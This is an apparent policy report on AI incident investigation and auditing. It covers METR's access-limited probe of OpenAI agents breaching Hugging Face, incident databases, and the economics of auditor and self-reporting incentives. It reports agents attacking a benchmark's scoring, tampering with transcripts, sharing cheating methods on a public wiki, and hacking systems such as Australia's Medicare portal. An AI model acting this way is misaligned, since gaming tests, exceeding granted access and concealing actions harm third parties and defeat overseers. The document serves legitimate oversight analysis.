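- They could answer seven agreed questions. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the agents' behaviour.
- They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs. The agreement also excluded similar behaviour during training since May, and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure.
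- OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR could tell readers if it thought the redactions had removed something important.
- The investigators did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and did not check its claims.

OpenAI saw much more of the investigators' work than they saw of OpenAI's. It received a private version of their findings, commented on drafts, and states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that their assessment informed its analysis. Both reports came out on August 26. The investigators' report was 91 pages and OpenAI's was 37, but Fortune (2026) notes that only OpenAI's covered the whole incident, from before the attack to the days after it. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account for everything outside the dates agreed for the outside investigation.

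The investigation was still worthwhile because its findings change what a developer should fix. OpenAI had originally reported that its agents broke in to steal the benchmark's solutions. The investigators concluded that stealing answers mattered less to the agents than understanding the scoring system, because many had already decided that their tasks were impossible. Guarding the answers more closely would do little to stop agents that respond to impossible tasks by attacking the test itself.

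The investigators also got more evidence by pointing out what was missing. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back, ran a broader search, and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. METR estimates that the final collection covered just over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board during the attack. OpenAI deserves credit for supplying the additional transcripts, though the prospect of a published report describing the gaps probably helped too.

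The investigators also could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They therefore could not test whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse. They relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, some of which the agents had tampered with.

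### Access as a form of payment

METR wrote that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". METR nevertheless stands by its substantive claims and conclusions. The investigators also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

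There is no evidence that METR changed a finding to please OpenAI. But most people will know the 91-page report only from its summary, so what METR chose to emphasize matters. Readers cannot tell whether METR would have chosen differently if it did not need OpenAI's goodwill.

Depending on a developer for access can influence an investigator much as a fee can. METR needs unreleased models, internal records and conversations with staff, which only developers can provide, and a developer that dislikes a report can refuse the next request. METR's donors could keep paying salaries, which makes it less vulnerable than an auditing firm that loses a major client, but it would be much less able to do the work they fund. METR also receives free credits, which have a cash value, and uses them for general research and engineering as well as for assessing companies.

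In one respect, a public-spirited investigator may be under more pressure to soften a report than a commercial one. An auditing firm that offends a client mainly hurts itself, but METR worried that a harsh report could make developers less willing to admit any outside investigator, which would leave the public knowing less about later incidents. A ban on company money wouldn't remove this motive, because an investigator could act on it without expecting any personal gain.

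Critics have made a broader case against METR's independence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" and compared the arrangement to placing government supervisors inside banks. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot dismiss its supervisor. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

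Social ties are a problem, but replacing METR with private auditors or government evaluators might not remove them, because both recruit from the same small group of experts. Giving the evaluator legal authority over the company would make more difference.

METR's terms have varied from one job to the next. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers had seen only its internal risk report. That same month, Anthropic began giving a METR team the access that Amodei had promised (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

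METR then studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, with much fuller access. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe how far they depended on the redacted evidence. Deeper access may often bring heavier redaction, because the investigator sees more that the company wants to keep from competitors.

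Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, had already argued in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the field cannot develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She thinks much of the current talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If she is right, other researchers need the evidence itself so that they can challenge an investigator's reading of it. Because of Anthropic's redactions, they mostly have to take the investigators' conclusions on trust.

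### What fuller access would involve

The legal scholars Arnold and Llerena, whose account of the breach appeared earlier, argue that a developer should not be able to decide whether anyone investigates it. As far as they know, everyone who examined the breach "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent", according to Common Dreams. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects the argument that intellectual property makes outside access impossible. She points out that nuclear and aircraft companies also care about their secrets, yet outsiders still get access to their systems.

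METR proposed a more systematic arrangement shortly before it entered OpenAI's offices. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to record every incident in which an agent acts against its developer's or user's intentions, then investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. The table compares METR's proposal with what the investigators got at OpenAI.

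| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved | Could use the model behind about 5% of the agents, but not the main one |
| See complete transcripts or recreate the conditions | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them missing small parts |
| Interview staff | Spoke to nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training data for earlier examples | Out of scope |
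| Test whether the agents would have done something worse | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs address the cause | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months if necessary | Six days on site |

METR also thinks narrower investigations are useful for giving the public basic facts quickly, and its work at OpenAI fits that description. The later stages would be harder to arrange. Searching a developer's training data could expose some of its most valuable secrets. METR would also like to remove parts of the data to see how a model's behaviour changes, which could be expensive.

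METR's proposal depends on companies agreeing to it, so it would not by itself end nonprofits' reliance on developers' goodwill. Arnold and Llerena's proposal would come closer, because a developer could not punish an unwelcome report by shutting out investigators who had a legal right to return. A nonprofit that worked alongside such an investigative body could keep its independent funding and worry less about whether developers would invite it back.

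### Finding incidents without permission

Some outsiders avoid the problem by working only with public information. In late August, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd were searching the open web for traces of unauthorized AI agents. They helped uncover more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. OpenAI's agents had used the site to share ways of cheating on their tasks. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI had known about this activity for weeks and had not disclosed it.

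OpenAI had not given the researchers any access that it could withdraw, and it had no draft to redact. But the incident dated from May, and the researchers found it only because the agents had left their messages on a public website. They could not have found a similar message board inside OpenAI's systems.

Public incident databases similarly collect cases that journalists, researchers or victims already know about. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database, while AIAAIC is an independent project that depends heavily on volunteers. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization funded by its member countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to process news coverage. None of the three needs a developer's consent to publish a case.

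Automation lets the OECD's incident monitor cover a lot of news, but it can merge separate incidents into one entry. The OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) combines separate breaches by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in one AI-written summary. Counting entries could therefore give the wrong number of incidents. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's information as its official view.

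Self-driving cars provide the best available test of what news-based collection misses. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database for January 2019 to February 2025. The database never recorded more than four incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions.

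The database missed most collisions, and its monthly counts barely rose and fell with the true total, so it was also a poor guide to trends. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for late news reports raised it only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant.

Abraham and colleagues then used each source separately to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources agreed on 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced agreement on 9.7%. A standard measure called Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement on chance:

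kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.06

A score of 1 would mean perfect agreement, so the database was almost no help in identifying the phases found in the mandatory reports. The test is a little harsh because the database also included some crashes outside California and crashes of Teslas under human supervision. Journalists also have good reason to ignore minor scrapes that a company must report to the state. Even so, policymakers should not use the number of entries in such a database to judge whether AI is becoming more dangerous.

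They would also need to know how much people were using the technology. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the database's monthly count of self-driving incidents stayed roughly flat while the cars drove many more miles. Incidents per mile appeared to fall, although the trend was not statistically significant. Nobody publishes an equivalent of miles driven for most AI systems.

The databases are much better at preserving individual cases. From the entries, Abraham and colleagues could tell that Waymo had arrived on California's roads, that its competitor Cruise had expanded, and that Cruise had withdrawn after a serious accident. By September 2025, the AI Incident Database also contained 296 incidents involving deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The creators of deepfakes are often anonymous and no regulator counts the cases, so a scheme that relied on developers' reports would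 probably have missed most of them.

Public databases have an incentive problem of their own, because alarming findings attract attention. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post stating that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian reported that such fraud was happening "on an industrial scale", attributing this to a "study". Abraham and colleagues, one of whom works for the Responsible AI Collaborative, cite this as a warning about how much weight people give such statements. They recommend that panels of experts combine incident reports with other data before declaring that a risk has entered a new phase. This would be slower, but it might discourage a small nonprofit from exaggerating to get noticed.

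### Open models and agents

Even a perfect arrangement between investigators and frontier developers would miss incidents that the developers cannot see. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, often without the developer knowing what it does. Matias and Zhang (2026) make this argument in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their memo for Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab. They wrote the memo in response to New York's RAISE Act, which they consider an important step but too narrow.

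Matias and Zhang find a June 2026 demonstration more worrying than the Hugging Face breach. University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang add that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. The computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to what an agent built on it can do, so they would also consider the agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and where people deploy it.

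They want incident reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including businesses that build and deploy agents using other companies' models. They also want New York to make reporting cheaper, set standards for reports and for analysis after an incident, and require strong rules on documenting and minimizing conflicts of interest. Common standards would help the public databases, which now have to piece together cases from news stories that vary widely in quality.

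The proposal would be hard to enforce. New York can identify a handful of frontier developers, but it could not easily find every small company that adapts an open model, let alone an anonymous criminal. When a model runs on a private computer, there may be no developer for METR to ask for access, and the victim may be the only person willing to report what happened.

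## Does it matter who chooses and pays the auditor?

Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the White House accord all let an AI developer choose and pay its own auditor. Critics see an obvious conflict of interest. Supporters answer that auditors also have reputations, and sometimes licences, to protect. Both motives are real, and researchers have measured which is stronger in other industries. The best evidence comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India. When it changed who chose and paid the auditors and how closely they were checked, false passes fell by about 80%.

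### The auditor's arithmetic

Suppose an auditor finds a serious problem at a client. It can report the problem honestly or shade the finding, for instance by calling a serious weakness minor. An auditor that cares only about money will shade the finding if:

s × F > q × L

- F is the future fees the auditor expects from this client.
- s is how much an honest bad report raises the chance of losing those fees.
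- q is the chance that somebody exposes a false good report.
- L is what the auditor would then lose through fines, lawsuits, a cancelled licence or the departure of other clients.

In an invented example, a client is worth $3 million in future fees to its auditor, and an honest report raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. A false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $10 million. On average, the honest report costs the auditor 0.4 × $3 million = $1.2 million, and the false one costs 0.05 × $10 million = $0.5 million. The auditor is therefore $0.7 million better off on average with the false report, even though exposure would cost more than three times what the client is worth.

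A reformer can change any of these numbers:

| Change | Expected cost of honesty (s × F) | Expected cost of shading (q × L) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $0.5 million | Shading |
| Random assignment cuts s from 0.4 to 0.1 | $0.3 million | $0.5 million | Honesty |
| Back-checks raise q from 0.05 to 0.2 | $1.2 million | $2 million | Honesty |
| Penalties raise L from $10 million to $25 million | $1.2 million | $1.25 million | Honesty, barely |

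Random assignment works because the client can no longer replace an auditor it dislikes. Some risk of bias may remain, for example if the auditor hopes to sell the client other services. Back-checks, in which someone else repeats a sample of the auditor's work, make a false report more likely to be caught. Raising penalties helps only up to a point, because an auditing firm with $15 million in assets cannot lose $25 million. Very large penalties could also drive away honest firms, since any auditor can miss a problem by accident.

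Changing who pays the auditor does little by itself. If a public fund pays but the developer can still switch firms next year, s stays at 0.4.

The formula leaves out auditors who never consciously weigh the money. Some psychologists argue that people deeply involved in a client's interests cannot stay impartial even if they try. If they are right, changing the incentives might achieve very little.

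### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied the part of this system in which plants hire private firms as auditors. The auditor visits three times a year to measure pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

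The safeguards were quite strict on paper. The regulator recertified each audit team every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certification for a false report. (Illinois does not license AI auditors at all.) Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Among plants that reported a payment, the average was about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, but proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

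The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put 233 into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
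- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to back-check 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within about ten days.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. The half whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also visited a sample of plants in the ordinary system, whose auditors had no warning that this might happen. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the pollution auditors reported with the plants' actual pollution under both systems.

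In the ordinary system, auditors' reports were very different from the back-checks. For airborne particles, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, but 59% of the back-check readings were over it. Auditors also disproportionately reported readings just inside the limit.

| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
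| Back-check particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely passed, all pollutants | About 29% | About 5% |
| Auditors' average reading compared with the back-check, in standard deviations | 0.30 too low | 0.09 too low |

The reform removed most, but not all, of the false reporting. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution at the plants that could not dismiss it, so better firms joining the reformed scheme cannot explain the result. The result also counts against the strong version of the psychologists' argument, that these auditors could not be impartial, because they became much more accurate when the terms changed.

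Plants in the reformed system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in independent measurements taken about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic pollution in water, which had a standard deviation of about 203 milligrams per litre and a legal limit of 30, that would be a reduction of about 43 milligrams per litre. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

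However, the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, apparently because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. It issued a closure warning or cut off electricity in over 70% of cases where a plant was at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% where a plant was less than 50% over. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also account for part of the estimated effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

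They tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, and warn that both figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which part of the reform worked?

Nobody knows how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all the changes and the sample was too small to test them separately. A government that copied only random assignment, or only back-checks, might not get the same result.

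The bonus and the back-checks each seem to have had an effect of their own. Auditors' reported readings at the reformed plants fell gradually during the first year, probably because the plants were getting cleaner, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when the bonus began. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked also became more accurate at plants in the ordinary system, where they had previously had no reason to expect a check. Both findings are weaker than the main result because the researchers did not randomize these changes.

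Higher pay alone probably didn't make the reports more accurate. Audit firms that worked under both systems had the extra income either way, but they reported more accurately only under the reformed one.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another, and the formula above supports this. An auditor who is paid more but not monitored can take the extra money without doing better work. If auditors are back-checked but not assigned, they can still win clients through a reputation for leniency. Assignment alone does not help if the fee is too low to cover the work, because the auditor will skip the measurements.

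It is hard to know whether any one part of the Gujarat scheme would work alone. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways of paying AI auditors. A central fund is an obvious candidate, but Gujarat combined it with assigning auditors and back-checking their work.

The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues point out that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Better auditors cannot help when a company avoids the audit, and roughly 30% of the plants under each system filed no audit report in a typical year, in some cases because they disputed the requirement or were willing to risk a penalty.

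### Inspecting suppliers' factories

Some other researchers studied far more audits, but without an experiment. Western brands commonly require their overseas suppliers to meet standards on child labour, wages and fire safety, and use auditors to check. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory at different times, which removes the effect of some factories being worse than others.

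The average audit recorded 6.5 violations. Auditors recorded 8% fewer when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before.

The 8% difference is much smaller than the one in Gujarat. One possible reason is that the brand usually decided which factories to audit and who would pay. If a supplier pays an auditor that somebody else has chosen, the auditor has less reason to please the supplier. But Short and colleagues could not separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying the auditor. They also had no back-checks, so nobody knows how many violations the auditors missed under either arrangement.

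Auditors' competence mattered at least as much as who paid them. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, compared with a difference of 0.6 associated with who paid. A law that focuses on auditors' financial ties and has few requirements for their skills could leave as many problems undetected as it helps auditors find.

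Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020) found in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing* that one global clothing brand's own auditors outperformed independent ones. This doesn't support letting AI developers audit themselves, because the brand was checking its business partners and had reason to want to find problems before a journalist did. The equivalent for AI would be a large customer or an insurer sending its own staff to inspect a developer.

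### Bond ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to buy the ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival S&P followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year gap as a natural experiment and compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

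When only Moody's charged bond issuers for ratings, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The average increase was about 20% of a rating category, which lowered the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved it about $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect from a conflict of interest.

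But a higher rating can still be accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same changes and found that once issuers paid, the agencies became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors still paid. This could mean that S&P's ratings were too low before 1974. A company that pays for a rating might also share more information with the agency, which would help explain the improvement.

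The two findings can both be true, since an agency could become better informed overall and still favour its most valuable clients. The finding about better information suggests that an auditor the AI developer resents may learn less than one it has hired. An assigned auditor would need a legal right to information to make up for any lost cooperation.

Every payer has interests. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that raters paid by investors can bias their ratings to suit those investors' positions. The bias was weaker when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who could scrutinize the rating. A government that paid for audits of an AI developer while buying its models might have a similar conflict of interest.

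### Competition for customers who want to pass

Supporters of independent verification organizations (IVOs) expect competition to keep standards high, but studies of vehicle testing suggest that competition lowers them when customers want leniency.

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' exhaust emissions and fixes the price. Garages can still compete for customers by being lenient, and a loyal customer brings valuable repair work. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. New entrants were especially lenient when they faced competition. Each additional competitor, up to about the sixth, made testing more lenient, but by a smaller amount each time.

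One solution is to give each market to a single inspector, as Chile did with vehicle inspections. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) finds that false results appeared there as soon as inspectors had to compete. Switching to one inspector per market lowered approval rates and produced large, lasting cuts in emissions, with no loss of service quality. Inspectors can still compete for the right to serve a market, but not for individual drivers afterwards.

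A government could do something similar with AI by inviting bids to audit each developer for a fixed term. Auditors would then compete on whatever criteria the government used to judge the bids. Brundage and colleagues want the number of auditors to grow rapidly. The extra capacity is badly needed, but if developers choose their own auditors, that growth could make audits more lenient.

Stricter standards can also achieve less than expected if the testers are lenient. Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A tougher safety standard for AI might likewise produce sudden improvements in audit results without making the systems safer.

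### Digital companies and the auditors they hire

The closest precedents for AI audits come from large technology companies. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) finalized a privacy settlement with Facebook that required an independent assessment of the company's privacy programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users through a quiz app. The data turned out to cover tens of millions of people.

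The public record does not show whether PwC was lenient with its client. PwC may have softened its findings, or it may never have seen the evidence. An assessor can conscientiously confirm that a company's stated controls exist and operate without discovering what those controls failed to stop.

The FTC's 2019 remedy addressed both possibilities. The agency fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for later assessments. The new order lets the FTC approve and remove the assessor, who must gather and test evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what Facebook's managers say. Facebook still pays, but an assessor that the FTC can remove has more to lose from a lenient report than one that answers only to Facebook.

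HireVue, which sells AI hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites the conflicted reporting of that audit as evidence that a company can manipulate even a hired consultant's work if it controls publication. Illinois will let developers redact their own audit reports, which leaves room for the same problem.

The EU has tried the auditee-pays model on a larger scale. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year, at their own expense. The platform picks the auditor, within limits:

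- The fee may not depend on the result.
- The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters for 12 months before or after the audit.
- The same auditor may not do the job for more than ten years in a row.

Ten years is a long time to protect a valuable contract. Gujarat's limit was three years, and its auditors still falsified their readings.

The first reports came out in late 2024, and several contained negative conclusions on particular duties, so auditors that platforms choose and pay do sometimes criticize their clients. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the audits were accurate. Gujarat's auditors also failed some plants, and only the back-checks revealed how many more should have failed. The European Commission also investigates some of the same platforms, so researchers could eventually compare its findings with the auditors'.

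### Reputation, liability and knowing the client

The main argument for letting companies hire their own auditors is that auditors have a reputation to protect. An auditor's signature is valuable only if people believe it, so a firm with many clients might report honestly on one, and risk losing it, to keep its signature valuable to the rest. Duflo and colleagues accept that this motive should be stronger where a few large firms dominate the market, and report some evidence that a reputation for accuracy brought higher fees even in Gujarat. But they conclude from recent American history that reputation does not reliably keep reporting honest without regulatory oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

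Arthur Andersen is the famous example. It was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and earned about $52 million from its audit client Enron in 2000. Enron collapsed the next year, and the scandal destroyed Andersen. The risk of losing the whole firm did not prevent the audit failure, perhaps because nobody at Andersen thought exposure was likely. Even a very large potential loss (L) does little to deter an auditor who believes the probability of exposure (q) is close to zero.

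Congress responded in 2002 by creating a nonprofit body to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for making companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed. *Accounting's Big Lie*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, points out that companies still choose and pay their auditors and can dismiss them, and that the largest companies pay tens of millions of dollars a year.

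Liability could reinforce reputation by letting people who relied on a careless audit sue the auditor. Investors who lose money on false accounts have an obvious claim. It is much less clear who could sue over a careless AI audit, since the victims of a cyberattack may never have read it. Brundage and colleagues list clear liability rules among the conditions for a working audit system, but the June draft of the federal bill would have shielded IVOs from liability, making L smaller.

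Keeping the same auditor also has a practical advantage, because a new one has to learn how the client works. Managers of factory auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending someone back to a familiar site makes the audit quicker and cheaper. But Short and Toffel, who review studies from several fields in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, conclude that familiarity also makes auditors more lenient. The effect in the factory audits was modest, with returning auditors recording 4% fewer violations. An AI developer is much harder to understand than a garment factory, so its auditor's experience is probably worth more. Keeping the auditing firm for several years while changing the individual auditors would preserve some of that knowledge.

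### A market with a handful of very large clients

A firm that audits frontier AI developers might lose more income by failing a client than a New York garage does by failing a car. The garage loses one driver, but the audit firm might have only a few possible clients, each worth a large part of its income.

If F in the earlier example were $30 million instead of $3 million, and nothing else changed, an honest report would cost the auditor $12 million on average. The auditor would lose only $10 million from a false report even if it were certain to be exposed, so back-checking alone would not be enough. At a 5% chance of exposure, the penalty would have to exceed $240 million, which few specialist firms could pay. The remaining option is to reduce s by taking away the developer's power to replace the auditor. This calculation leaves out that a larger client might also bring more scrutiny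 and a larger L. But the bond rating evidence is consistent with it, since S&P's ratings rose most clearly where the fees were larger.

Random assignment can work with very few auditors. With three qualified firms, a developer would have a one-in-three chance of drawing the same one again and could not improve those odds. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about the client is expensive, which would suit AI audits. An assigned auditor might still depend on the developer, because it may need the developer's goodwill for access, as METR does, or its staff may hope to work there.

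The effect is unlikely to be as large for AI audits as it was in Gujarat. Auditors there sold cheap reports that the regulator barely read, so they could invent numbers without anyone noticing. Journalists, rivals and researchers will read the first AI audits closely, which makes fabrication less likely. An auditor who wanted to please the client would more probably narrow the scope, leave out a test or soften the summary. The gap might therefore be closer to the 8% in the factory audits than to the one in Gujarat, but nobody has measured it for AI.

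Back-checks would also be harder to interpret, because two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers. A second team could still rerun the tests and check whether the first had left out an inconvenient result. Because there are so few developers, a government could afford to check every audit this way instead of one in five. It could start with the auditors that developers are hiring to meet the White House's December 31 deadline, since it is too late to assign those at random.

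## Will companies and their staff report what could hurt them?

Under the laws and bills passed or proposed so far, an AI developer would face an audit once or twice a year. Between audits, its staff are usually the first to know that something has gone wrong, and the company decides whether anyone else finds out. Disclosure can bring fines, lawsuits and embarrassment. A reporting scheme therefore needs to make silence worse for the company than disclosure, or provide a way for the information to get out without the company's approval.

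### When silence is cheaper

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added self-reporting to the standard economic model of law enforcement, in which people weigh a penalty by the chance that the authorities will catch them. In a simple version of the model, a developer that cares only about money reports an incident if:

R < p × H

- R is the cost of reporting, including fines, lawsuits, lost customers, engineers' time and any secrets that competitors learn.
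- p is the chance that somebody discovers the incident anyway.
- H is what discovery would cost the company after it had hidden the incident.

Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million (R), being caught hiding it costs $40 million (H), and the chance of being caught is 0.1 (p). Hiding the incident then costs 0.1 × $40 million = $4 million on average, which is $6 million less than reporting it, even though being caught costs four times as much as reporting.

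| Change | Cost of reporting (R) | Expected cost of hiding (p × H) | What pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $4 million | Silence |
| Safe harbour cuts R to $3 million | $3 million | $4 million | Reporting |
| Inspections raise p from 0.1 to 0.3 | $10 million | $12 million | Reporting |
| Penalties for hiding raise H to $120 million | $10 million | $12 million | Reporting |

Operators differ in which of these numbers they can change. A body like NASA can lower R by offering confidentiality, but it can't do much about p or H. A regulator can raise p by sending inspectors and raise H by fining companies for concealment, though its power to punish the incident itself also raises R. An insurer can raise H by refusing to pay claims over incidents that a customer hid. Outside researchers, like those who found OpenAI's agents trading messages on a German programming site, can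 raise p without legal powers.

A safe harbour removes only the legal part of R. If $4 million of the $10 million came from fines and lawsuits and the rest from lost customers and trade secrets, complete immunity would still leave R at $6 million, and the company would stay silent. Immunity may therefore encourage less reporting from AI developers than it did from pilots, who have no trade secrets to lose.

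If leniency let a company report without penalty, the company would have less reason to prevent incidents. Kaplow and Shavell propose setting the penalty for reporting slightly below what a company could expect to pay, on average, if it kept quiet. In the example, that would be a little under $4 million. The company would then report, but would have almost as much reason to prevent incidents as before. The authorities would also save the expense of detecting the incident, and the company would face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one.

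The state fines for frontier developers are too small to do much to discourage them from hiding incidents. In California, New York and Illinois, the maximum for a first violation is $1 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, that adds $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident. METR used computing credits worth four times that amount to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The EU's maximum fine is much larger for big developers, at 3% of worldwide turnover. For a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, it would add $30 million at the same odds.

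If fines were all that mattered, developers would probably disclose very little to American states. The record from 2026 is more mixed than that.

### What companies disclosed in 2026

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | Who told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | September 10 | Australia's prime minister, by September 24 |
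| Google's Gemini broke into three companies | May | Late July | By September 18 | The Wall Street Journal; Google confirmed it on September 18 |
| Anthropic's Claude sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | July 18 | Late September | Early October | Anthropic, October 9 |
| An Anthropic model filed 20 US visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By October 9 | By October 9 | Anthropic, October 9 |

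The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI noticed this almost two months later, during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which it had started because of the Hugging Face breach. It told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

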